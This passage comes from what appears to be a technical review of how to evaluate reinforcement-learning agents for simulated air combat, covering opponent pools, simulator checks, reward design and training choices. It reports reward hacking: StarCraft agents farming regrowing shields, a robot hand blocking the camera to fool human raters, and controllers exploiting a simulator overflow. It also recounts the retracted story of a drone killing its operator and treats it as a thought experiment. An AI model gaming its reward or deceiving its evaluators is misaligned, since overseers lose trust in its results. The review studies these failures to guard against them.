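Now suppose that the pool contains A, C and nine agents that fight like B, as could easily happen when self-play keeps saving similar copies. If every agent fights every other agent, A wins 74% of its fights and ranks first. C wins 26% and ranks last, even though it beats A four times out of five. Software that favours highly rated opponents would seldom choose C, so A would get little practice against the only opponent that usually beats it.

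Real pools can produce this kind of reversal. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for a card game. One agent did best against each of four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models) but finished near the bottom of a playoff among the trained agents. It had played unusually many training games against fixed opponents, which apparently made it better against unfamiliar play but worse against the other trained agents.

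A developer should publish the win rate for every pair of agents. An agent's win rate against its most difficult opponent matters more than its rating, because an enemy who discovers that weakness will fight the way that opponent does.

### What happened in Go

The strongest evidence that self-play leaves gaps comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program learned to create positions in which KataGo misjudges the safety of a ring-shaped group of its own stones and loses the group. It won 97% of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo.

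*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that amateurs easily beat the second program. One of the original researchers, an experienced player, learned its trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Letting KataGo calculate much further ahead did not reliably prevent these losses.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, starts a small share of the practice games from positions typical of the attack. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But a new attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo itself, used a different trick to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games. Another used a larger ring of stones to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

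For the second defence, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, usually in more than 95% of games. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, then won 81% of games against it. When the program searched much deeper, the last of the nine attackers won 42% of games. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and the ring attack worked on that too.

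The defences stopped known attacks and made new ones harder to find when the program had plenty of time to search, but none of them removed the weakness. Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. In self-play, the opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way, so it never exposes the mistake both sides share.

Simulator error cannot explain the weakness in Go, because the rules are exact and both players see the whole board. An air combat agent could have the same kind of weakness as well as the errors in its simulator. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program, which an enemy air force normally could not do. But people may find such weaknesses with fewer attempts. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), an agent for competitive Pokémon won matches against an expert, yet strong human players could adapt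 and beat it after enough games in a row. Opponents trained specifically against the top-rated agents won about 100% of the time.

### Air combat agents against unfamiliar opponents

Published air combat studies use much weaker tests than these. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an attack policy against its version from the previous training stage. With simulated F-16s, the newer version won 64% of fights and lost 15%. With the less agile A-4, it won 56% and lost 19%. These results show that training improved the policy, but the older version is too similar to serve as an unfamiliar opponent.

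In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated two-against-two combat beyond visual range and trained their agent against a pool of up to 50 opponents. Its win rate in training settled at about 90%. They then tested it in 1,000 engagements from random starting conditions against agents trained by each of four other methods. They report a clear advantage over all four, but give the win rates only in a chart.

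With 1,000 engagements, chance could shift the result by only about three percentage points either way, so the sample is large enough. The choice of opponents is the weak point. The four rival agents had trained against the same sequence of opponents in the same simulator, so they may share the winner's blind spots. The software also rated the difficulty of each opponent in the pool only by its win rate against one hand-written program, so it would treat two opponents with the same win rate as equally useful even if they fought in completely different ways.

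Li, Gao and colleagues trained one version of the agent only against opponents of fixed difficulty, and it achieved a high win rate in training. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the agent had learned to beat one strategy and little else. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not publish a test of this version against other opponents, which could have confirmed it.

The drone experiments by Tang and colleagues come closest to a proper test with published figures. They matched pursuers against escaping drones they had never trained with. Against escaping drones trained with a randomly sampled pool, the best learned pursuers kept the target in view 77% of the time, compared with 66% for the best of three conventional guidance methods. The ranking of pursuers changed with the opponent. The experiments were one-against-one chases between small drones in an arena six metres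 wide, which is very different from a missile fight.

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the companies received the laboratory's agents in advance and could train against them. Fights between the companies' agents were therefore better evidence of how well each agent coped with tactics it had not trained against.

### Replaying flights

The simplest way to check a simulator is to make it repeat a real flight. Engineers start it from the recorded position, speed and attitude, feed in the recorded stick and throttle commands, and compare the simulated path with the real one.

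Engineers should compare the simulator with recorded flights over short stretches, because errors accumulate. A constant error of 1 foot per second squared in the simulated acceleration shifts the aircraft by half a foot after one second, 50 feet after ten seconds and 1,800 feet after a minute, so even a good simulator can look bad over a full minute. Restarting it from the recorded state every few seconds shows where the errors arise, such as only in hard turns or only at low speed. The flights used for this test must not be ones the engineers used to adjust the simulator.

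The flight data must also include the manoeuvres that the policy flies. Engineers often fit their models to flights by human pilots, as both drone teams did. The policy can then fly a manoeuvre that no pilot flew, such as a sustained push at negative g, for which nobody has checked the model. Engineers can find such gaps quickly by comparing the highest and lowest g, speed and angle of attack in the flight data with those in the policy's simulated flights.

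In a second version of the test, the policy does the flying. Engineers start the simulator where a real test flight began and compare what the policy does in each. Tang and colleagues did this for ten flights. The pursuer kept its target in view 63.8% of the time in simulation and 64.1% in the air. But the results varied three times as much between real flights as between simulated ones, and the escaping drone's top speeds were 16% lower in the air. Errors can cancel out in an average, so engineers also need to compare the spread of results and the flight paths.

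### Changing one parameter at a time

Replay measures the simulator's error. To find out whether the policy depends on that error, the evaluator changes one property of the simulator and flies the policy again without retraining it. Everything else stays fixed, including the random starting conditions. The evaluator increases the change in steps until the policy fails.

| What to change | What to look for |
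|---|---|
| Drag, thrust and weight | late pull-outs, or too little speed after a hard turn |
| Delay between command and response | oscillation and overshooting |
| Errors in the opponent's reported position | turns in response to movements that did not happen |
| Gaps in the opponent's track | continued attack on an old position |
| The missile's speed and turning ability | escapes that succeed only against the original missile |

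A point of failure is useful only when compared with what engineers know about the real aircraft. Suppose a policy starts to lose control when the delay reaches 80 milliseconds. If the real delay is between 40 and 50, the margin is comfortable. If engineers know only that it is under 100, the policy is not ready to fly, however well it scores at 50. The evaluator should also compare each point of failure with the range used in domain randomisation, since the drone results suggest that performance can collapse outside that range.

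As with target recognition, a few final runs should change several properties at once, starting with those that came closest to causing a failure on their own. A policy may fly safely with either extra weight or extra delay but crash with both.

### Holding out opponents

Before training begins, someone other than the developers should set some opponents aside for testing. These should include a simple scripted aircraft, an agent from another team, an agent that copies recorded pilots, and human pilots in a simulator. An agent trained from another random seed, or a later copy from the same self-play run, is not different enough. The set should include weak and eccentric opponents as well as strong ones, because the Go program KataGo lost to a player that any amateur could beat.

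Developers also need outside opponents during training, as *Territory Paint Wars* recommends, to catch a collapse that does not show in self-play scores. These opponents must be separate from those held back for the final test, just as withheld images must not be used to tune an image recogniser.

The evaluator should report the result against each held-out opponent separately and count dangerous decisions separately from lost fights. If an agent wins 90% of its fights against each of nine opponents and 10% against the tenth, its average is 82%. The developers need to find out how the tenth opponent wins. If they add it to the training pool, they need a new opponent with different tactics to replace it in the test.

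## Checking the reward

A policy learns only what its reward encourages, even in an accurate simulator with varied opponents. If the reward differs slightly from what the designers wanted, the policy tends to learn to exploit the difference, and it gets better at doing so with longer training.

### Why designers add smaller rewards

The obvious reward for air combat, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, is hard to learn from because an untrained policy moves the controls almost at random and hardly ever wins. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* points out that an agent might never get its opponent into the contest's narrow gun cone by chance, and would then have nothing to learn from.

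Discounting makes a distant win even harder to learn from. The policies that flew the aircraft in Lockheed Martin's agent made 50 decisions a second, and in training, each step's reward counted 1% less than the previous step's. A reward ten seconds away therefore counted 0.7% as much as an immediate one.

Designers deal with this by reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for things that usually lead to a win, such as a good angle, range or speed. Li and colleagues, for example, give 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss, add a reward for pointing at a nearby enemy, and subtract a penalty when a missile is approaching. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) uses a similar mixture but adds no reward for cooperative tactics, such as concentrating fire on one enemy, to avoid over-engineering.

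An agent may pursue the smaller rewards instead of the win. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of this. In one, agents in the combat game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again to earn more reward, instead of destroying the units. An air combat designer who rewards each new radar lock could have the same problem, because an agent can break a lock and regain it.

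### When following pays more than winning

In an invented dogfight with a limit of 300 seconds, the agent earns 50 for a win, −50 for a loss and 0 for a draw, plus 1 for every second in firing position behind its opponent. It reaches that position after 60 seconds, and the opponent cannot escape. The agent can then attack, which takes ten seconds and ends the fight, or follow the opponent until time runs out.

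attack = (10 × 1) + 50 = 60

follow = 240 × 1 = 240

Following brings four times as much reward. It still brings more, about 91 against 55, if each second's reward counts 1% less than the one before, measured from the moment the agent gets behind its opponent. Training would therefore produce an agent that flies very well but keeps following and never wins.

The simplest fix is to change the weight. At 0.1 per second, a successful attack earns 51 and following earns 24. But if the attack wins only 70% of the time and loses the other 30%, it earns 21 on average, and following again earns more.

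| Reward for position | Attack that always wins | Attack that wins 70% | Follow to the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 per second | 60 | 30 | 240 |
| 0.1 per second | 51 | 21 | 24 |
| Potential-based | 50 | 20 | 0 |

If only wins and losses count, the riskier attack still scores higher than a draw, by 20 to 0. Adding even the small position reward makes the draw score higher.

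The last row uses potential-based shaping. The designers give every situation a score, called its potential, and reward only changes in the score:

extra reward = γ × potential of next situation − potential of current situation

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. For simplicity, let γ be 1, and let the potential be 10 in firing position behind the opponent and 0 everywhere else, including after the fight. Getting into that position then earns 10 at once, so the agent gets immediate feedback that it did something useful. Staying there earns nothing, and leaving or ending the fight loses 10. Over a whole fight the additions cancel, so the last row of the table matches the first.

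In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such a term never changes which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents learning at once, showing that the term leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

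The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers the best possible policy, which training may not find in the time available. Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If that reward does not penalise collisions, shaping will not make the agent avoid them.

Small departures from the formula also matter. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes its reward for approaching a destination as potential-based but leaves out γ. The guarantee then holds exactly only if later rewards count in full. Otherwise, a small penalty for distance remains at every step. The penalty is probably harmless here, but an evaluator should check the formula rather than rely on the label. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping without the guarantee.

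For some tasks, the designers want a reward for following. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) gives its agent up to 1 per step for staying behind the opponent and nothing for ending the fight, because its stated aim is to follow the opponent as much as possible. This reward would become a problem if somebody reused the policy to win fights.

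### The reward behind Lockheed Martin's agent

The AlphaDogfight runner-up had three flying policies and a selector that switched between them. The same algorithm trained all three, and they differed mainly in their rewards and starting positions.

The control-zone policy's goal was to get behind its opponent and stay there. The position term in its reward added almost 1 per step for pointing at the opponent from directly behind, and subtracted about 1 for pointing at it from directly ahead. For the other two policies, the aggressive and conservative shooters, the designers replaced this term with a penalty that depended only on how far the nose pointed away from the opponent. With this one change, a head-on position carried no penalty, and both shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on, which human pilots avoid as a matter of basic safety.

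All three policies also earned a gun reward for having the opponent in their sights. For the conservative shooter, this reward hardly varied with distance. By the paper's formulas, it was about 2.9 per step at both 1,200 and 2,700 feet, although the contest's damage rate was six times higher at the shorter distance. A kill from 2,700 feet would therefore take six times as long and, before discounting, earn six times as much gun reward. Heavy discounting weakens this incentive to kill slowly, but nothing in the gun reward favoured the quicker kill. The paper reports that this policy prioritised keeping a scoring position even when the score was low. The aggressive shooter earned more for closer shots, and it took more damaging shots that could leave it open to a counterattack.

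A penalty of up to 4 per step began at around 1,300 feet to keep the aircraft above the 1,000-foot hard deck. None of the policies earned a separate reward for winning. The selector's reward consisted mostly of gun terms that resembled the contest's scoring, which limited how far the selector's choices could stray from what won fights.

Two of the paper's reward formulas, as printed, contradict its description of them. With the stated weights, the term meant to penalise being in the opponent's sights adds reward. The term meant to penalise getting too close applies only beyond about 800 feet. These are probably misprints, since the agent fought well, but the same errors in the training code would teach the agent to do the opposite of what its designers intended. An evaluator can catch such errors by running the reward code on a few known positions and checking the sign of each term.

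### Does shaping help?

DeMay and colleagues, who ran the trials, warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. They add that it limits how good a policy can become, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. They trained their own agents with curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves one step closer to the real task each time it wins often enough.

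*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared three rewards using the same algorithm. The agent had to reach a firing position behind a target that flew straight and level. One reward counted only the outcome and the time taken, a second added shaping for angle and distance, and a third began with the shaping and gradually removed it. The table shows how often each agent succeeded in 10,000 flights from each kind of start.

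| Reward | Advantage | Neutral | Head-on | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time only | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | 6.6% |
| With shaping | 100% | 3.7% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Shaping gradually removed | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% |

Temporary shaping helped, but permanent shaping did great harm. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the extra reward pulled the policy away from the original task. Every shaping term was a penalty, so an agent could limit its losses by ending the flight early, even in failure. The shaped agent seems to have learned to do this, since its flights from the neutral start lasted 23 seconds on average, compared with 40 for the agent trained on outcome and time.

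The 10,000 flights are narrower evidence than they appear, because they used only one starting state for each kind of start. The ranking also changed with the task. When agents trained by self-play fought each other, the permanently shaped agent won about 60% of its decided fights against the one trained on outcome and time, and the agent with temporary shaping beat both.

With enough computing power, designers may not need shaping. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents for a strategy game with and without it, using four seeds each. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points, an expected score of about 70%. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63%. The final agent trained for far longer on wins and losses alone and became better than any human. A flight simulator detailed enough for air combat runs much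 more slowly than a board-like game, so developers will probably keep using shaping there for some time.

### Rewarding the formation

With several friendly aircraft, designers must also decide whose success to reward. Dantas and colleagues first tried individual rewards, such as for getting close to an opponent or for an aircraft's own angular advantage. The two aircraft then pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. The researchers switched to giving both aircraft the same reward, averaged over every pair of opposing aircraft. Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots who watched recordings of the resulting policy recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

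Dantas and colleagues state that the early tests were qualitative and "not a controlled ablation", meaning that the team did not change the reward alone and measure the effect. The explanation is plausible, but the tests do not show how much of the improvement came from the team reward. A controlled comparison would involve training both versions with the same seeds and opponents, then measuring, for example, how long each aircraft spends without support.

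The team reward also has a weakness, because its angle term averages one aircraft's advantage with another's danger. Suppose four aircraft fly in a line, with a friendly one at the back, two enemies in the middle and the other friendly one in front. The rear aircraft has a perfect angle on both enemies, and both enemies have a perfect angle on the front one. The angle term averages these to 0, the same as if all four were in neutral positions, so it wouldn't penalise an agent for using its wingman as bait. Some commanders might accept that for an uncrewed aircraft, but they should make that decision themselves.

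### Closing too fast for a gun shot

Designers sometimes discover a missing reward term only in flight. Shield AI reports that in early X-62A test flights, pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance to the target. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety.

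This account comes from the developer, which gives no figures and does not state the rule or say whether engineers changed the reward or another part of training. Such a rule might limit closing speed to a tenth of the remaining distance per second, which would always leave at least ten seconds before a collision.

Before flight, the company expected its agents to win more than 90% of fights they began with an advantage and to lose fewer than 10% of those they began at a disadvantage. It also measured their smoothness of control, use of g and gun accuracy. The test rules required 1,000 feet of separation. An agent could meet all these requirements and still approach faster than the pilots thought wise.

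### The drone that did not attack its operator

The best-known story about a badly chosen military reward concerns a simulation that never took place. In June 2023, The Irish Times (2023) and many other outlets reported a talk in which Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences. He said the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it to hold fire.

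Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The story is not evidence about any real system, so anyone who needs a real example can use the StarCraft agents instead.

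### Checking a reward

The first check does not require training the agent. The evaluator writes down several complete fights, such as a quick win, a long chase that ends in a draw, and a win in which the agent shoots down a friendly aircraft. The evaluator then adds up the reward for each fight, ranks the fights by total, and compares the ranking with a commander's. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chose its penalties this way. An agent that destroys two opponents and then leaves the permitted area should finish with a negative total.

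After training, the evaluator scores the agent on measures that are not in the reward. These should come from the written definition of failure, and might include the closest approach to another aircraft, the time taken to win and the fuel left. It is especially useful to score versions saved throughout training, because if the reward keeps rising while one of these measures gets worse, the agent has probably found a loophole. A record of each reward term shows which terms to examine. The simulator in *BVR Sim* (2026) provides this record, and lets developers switch off any term by setting its weight to zero.

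Next, developers change one weight at a time, for example by halving and then doubling it, and retrain the policy. With four weights and five seeds, this takes 40 runs, plus five with the original reward. At seven hours each, as in the Brazilian simulator, the 45 runs would take about two weeks on one machine. Lockheed Martin's flying policies took up to a month each, so 45 runs could take almost four years. Developers whose runs take that long can test the most important weights first or use a simpler simulator.

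Lockheed Martin's results show why only one thing should change at a time. A version whose selector earned only gun rewards scored 91 wins minus losses, against 134 for the version that entered the contest. But one of its flying policies had also trained for a week longer. Later versions restored the missing reward terms and scored 119 and 126, but they also trained from a different mix of starting positions. Because of these other differences, the scores don't prove that the missing terms mattered, though they may well have.

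*AirNav* (2026), a study of drones that follow spoken-style directions, varied two reward weights between 0.5 and 2 while keeping everything else the same, and the success rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points. An air combat evaluator should look for the same stability in dangerous decisions as well as in wins, because an average can stay steady while near misses double.

Testing the removal of reward terms one at a time can also miss terms that have overlapping effects. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response* (2026) studied ten terms, including a bonus for moving and a penalty for staying still. Removing either might change little because the other still encourages movement, so developers should also test removing such pairs together.

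Finally, pilots review the episodes with the highest reward, because loopholes are most likely to show there and a suspiciously good score is itself a warning sign. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 project that used simulated evolution to design a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. Almost immediately, the project produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The controllers had exploited an overflow error in the simulator's calculation of the braking force.

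The evaluator should choose the episodes that pilots watch by total reward and by each reward term separately, and add some with a high reward but a poor result on an outside measure. Pilots should not see the scores while they watch. They also need several views and the flight data, because a single view can mislead them. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand trained on the judgements of people who watched video to decide whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

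If the developers change the reward because the pilots object to a manoeuvre, they have to repeat all of these checks. After researchers closed the shield loophole in StarCraft, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

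## Comparing algorithms, random seeds and software designs

Two developers who use the same simulator, opponents and reward can still train policies that fight differently if they choose different training algorithms, give the policy different inputs or let it act more or less often. Changing only the random seed also produces a different policy. To measure the effect of a design choice, an evaluator therefore has to separate it from this random variation.

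### Four algorithms in one simulator

Dantas and colleagues trained their two-against-two policies with four standard algorithms, using five seeds and 500,000 steps for each. All four also train a second network to estimate future reward, and use its estimates to improve the policy.

| Algorithm | How it learns | Result | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) | from the current policy's flights, with a limit on how far one update can change the policy | highest reward | 6.77 |
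| SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) | from stored past experience, with a bonus for varied actions | steady learning, lower reward than PPO | 5.72 |
| TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) | from stored past experience, using the lower of two reward estimates | early rise, then decline | 4.74 |
| A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) | from the current policy's flights, without PPO's limit | little progress | 4.10 |

The hours are averages for the version in which only the lead aircraft learned. PPO also came first when both friendly aircraft learned. The researchers suspect that TD3's early rise came from lucky random actions.

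The ranking supports using PPO in this simulator, but it is weak evidence about the algorithms in general. The team kept a software library's default settings, except for the batch size and the amount of experience collected between updates, which it set to 128 each. Nobody had tuned the defaults for air combat. SAC and TD3 usually update far more often than PPO, so using the same update interval for all of them may have held SAC and TD3 back. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent learned with SAC and finished second, so SAC can work in air combat when developers spend months on it.

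The task can also favour one algorithm. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained PPO and SAC to dock a simulated spacecraft. The task's designers had chosen its reward values with PPO in mind. With a penalty for breaking safety limits, PPO docked in 68% of tests and SAC in 0.5%. Both succeeded every time on an easier task, balancing a pendulum.

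Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce published comparisons of safe training methods. Some researchers had tuned their own method but left competing methods at default settings, or had given the competing methods harder starting conditions. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the comparison was fair. Developers who compare algorithms should therefore give each one the same number of tuning trials, using seeds and opponents kept out of the final comparison.

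### How much do seeds matter?

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found that reinforcement learning results can depend considerably on seeds, settings and even whose code a researcher uses. In one experiment, described in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. All the papers they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

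Here is an invented example. Five seeds of one algorithm produce policies that win 62%, 70%, 71%, 74% and 83% of their fights. The mean is 72% and the standard deviation is 7.6 points. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual formula for the uncertainty of the mean:

95% confidence interval ≈ mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of runs)

This gives 72 ± 6.6, or about 65% to 79%. The standard deviation measures how much retrained policies differ from one another, while the interval shows how precisely the developers know the average. With only five runs, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so statisticians replace 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the interval to between 63% and 81%. If a second algorithm averaged 78% with the same spread, the true difference could be anywhere from 5 points in favour of the first to 17 in favour of the second.

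Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues set the current standard for reporting in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They recommend intervals instead of single averages, and warn against significance tests that reduce a result to pass or fail. They also favour the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, because a single outlying run hardly affects it. Researchers can calculate its interval as in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by drawing 2,000 new samples from the runs, allowing repeats, recalculating the mean for each, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of those means.

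An evaluator should not use the interquartile mean to assess a policy's dangerous decisions. If two of eight seeds produce policies that fly into the ground, the interquartile mean leaves out those two. Developers should report such failures separately for each seed.

Some aerospace researchers still use a single seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) tested its design choices that way and acknowledges that the results are not statistically robust. It argues that the algorithm usually behaves consistently and that the differences were clear. This reasoning may hold for large effects on average reward, but one seed cannot show how often training goes wrong.

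Seeds also matter when developers choose which policy to fly. If they train ten policies from different seeds and pick the one with the best test score, part of its lead is probably luck. They should test the chosen policy again in new fights and use only the second score as evidence.

### What the policy receives

In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025) found that an extra input can harm a policy, even though the policy could learn to ignore it. In their simulated spacecraft task, the agent had to fly around a satellite and inspect 99 points on its surface. The agent always received its own position and velocity. The researchers trained it with every combination of three extra inputs, using ten seeds for each combination. The table shows interquartile means for five of the eight combinations.

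| Extra inputs | Complete inspections | Total reward | Fuel use (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Number of points inspected | 4% | 3.3 | 56.3 |
| Direction of uninspected points | 58% | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Sun angle and direction of uninspected points | 71% | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| All three | 48% | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The developers' standard design had three extra inputs: the number of points inspected, the Sun angle and the direction of uninspected points. They had added these one at a time during the project and had never removed one. Adding only the point count to agents with no extra inputs cut complete inspections from 83% to 4% and quadrupled fuel use. Removing it from the standard design raised success from 48% to 71%. The ranking also depends on the measure. Agents without extra inputs completed the most inspections, but those with only the Sun angle and direction inputs earned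 the most reward because they used a quarter of the fuel.

The closest air combat result comes from *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which a learned commander tells each aircraft whether to escape or which nearby opponent to attack. A commander that sensed the two closest opponents won 63.7% of fights, while one that sensed three won 48.2%. The third opponent probably also gave the commander another target to choose from, so the drop may reflect a harder decision as well as a longer observation.

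Developers should test each input by removing it and retraining the policy with several seeds, while keeping the rest of the design fixed. Removing an input from a finished policy without retraining it instead tests how the policy performs when a sensor fails.

### Heading commands or stick commands

A policy can move the control surfaces itself, as Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent did, or leave that to an autopilot. In *BVR Sim*, the standard policy chooses how much to change heading (up to 45 degrees), altitude (up to 80 metres) and speed (up to 80 metres per second), and whether to fire. With 15 heading changes, 15 altitude changes, nine speed changes and two firing options, it has 4,050 possible actions. The policy can learn tactics without first learning to keep the aircraft stable, but it can fly only the manoeuvres that those commands allow.

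The number and size of the control options can also matter. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) found that having small thrusts available was more important than having many thrust levels for an inspection task, while having many levels was more important for docking.

A policy that commands an autopilot also depends on how that autopilot responds. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, trained a policy to choose roll and pitch angles for a simulated F-16. A second learned network, the flight controller, moved the control surfaces to reach those angles. The researchers then replaced the learned flight controller with a PID controller, a conventional type that corrects an error according to its size, its accumulation over time and its trend. These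 are the win rates over 64 fights against each opponent:

| Opponent | With the learned controller | With the PID controller |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flying straight and level | 93.8% | 57.8% |
| First-generation policy | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| Second-generation policy | 84.4% | 31.3% |

With 64 fights, chance could shift each figure by up to about 12 points, too little to explain drops of 28 to 53 points. In one fight that Chai and colleagues plotted, the aircraft with the PID controller turned noticeably more slowly and lost.

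Chai and colleagues conclude that their policy is compatible with other flight controllers. The policy still worked with a controller it had not trained with, but it lost much of its advantage. An air force that plans to move mission software between airframes should expect a similar risk and repeat the combat tests with each airframe's own flight software.

### Decision rate and delay

A 300-second fight contains 15,000 decisions at 50 a second, but 60 at one every five seconds. According to *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), frequent decisions let the policy correct a bad action quickly, but make it harder to work out during training which decisions earned the reward. Very high rates also make exploration harder. Actions are random early in training, and *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) explains that when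 each one lasts only an instant, the situation barely changes and the agent learns little. In tests with 30 seeds on three simulated control tasks, the decision rate affected the performance of SAC and two other methods.

Changing the decision rate can unintentionally change the goal, because developers usually discount reward per decision. If each decision's reward counts 1% less than the one before, a reward loses half its value after 69 decisions. That takes 1.4 seconds at 50 decisions a second and almost six minutes at one every five seconds. To compare two rates fairly, developers have to adjust the discount so that reward loses value at the same speed in real time. If they double the interval between decisions, they must square the discount factor, so 0.99 becomes about 0.98.

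Chai and colleagues tried four decision intervals in a dogfight between two copies of their policy. One copy always decided every 0.25 seconds. When the other decided every 0.1, 0.25 or 1 second, the two aircraft destroyed each other. When it decided every four seconds, it was too slow to respond at critical moments and the opponent shot it down. The paper shows one fight for each interval, which is too few to estimate a win rate. The team also did not retrain the policy, so the test examines how slowly this policy can make decisions, not which interval is best for training.

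Frequent decisions can also amplify tiny numerical differences. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* reports that whether Lockheed Martin's agent won a fight sometimes depended on the type of graphics processor it ran on. Identical networks with identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The team suspected rounding differences, which added up over 50 decisions a second. It retrained the policies with the inputs cut to six decimal places and the actions to two. This removes most such differences, but two values on either side of a cut-off end up further apart than before. It is therefore safest to test on the same type of computer that the aircraft will carry.

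Delay means the policy acts on old information. The sensors, the policy's computation and the control surfaces all add delay. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total delay matters for choosing actions, so an evaluator can start by measuring that. If the sensor track is 60 milliseconds old, the policy takes 10 to compute and the controls take 50 to respond, the total is 120 milliseconds. Two jets closing at a combined 1,000 knots get about 200 feet closer in that time.

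A small increase in delay can cause a sudden, large drop in performance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) proves that in some tasks a certain delay does no harm, but one more step causes a substantial loss. In its example, the information needed for the best action arrives just too late. Similarly, a missile warning in air combat could become useless if it arrived too late for an effective turn. An evaluator should therefore test small steps of delay around the expected value, not only zero and the maximum.

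Training with delay does not always produce a policy that tolerates it. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Missile Autopilot Design* (2020) is the nearest published aerospace test, though it concerns a missile autopilot rather than a combat policy. It tried four maximum delays in training, and training converged only with the shortest, 5 milliseconds. The resulting autopilot performed worse than the original both without delay and with delays of up to 40 milliseconds. Developers who add delay to a simulator still have to check that the policy learned to handle it.

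### Memory and handovers

A policy without memory chooses each action from the current observation alone. If a target disappears from the radar, the policy cannot use the target's last known position unless other software supplies it. Gorton and colleagues cite an air combat study in which adding memory to the policy substantially improved performance, especially when the agent had only partial information.

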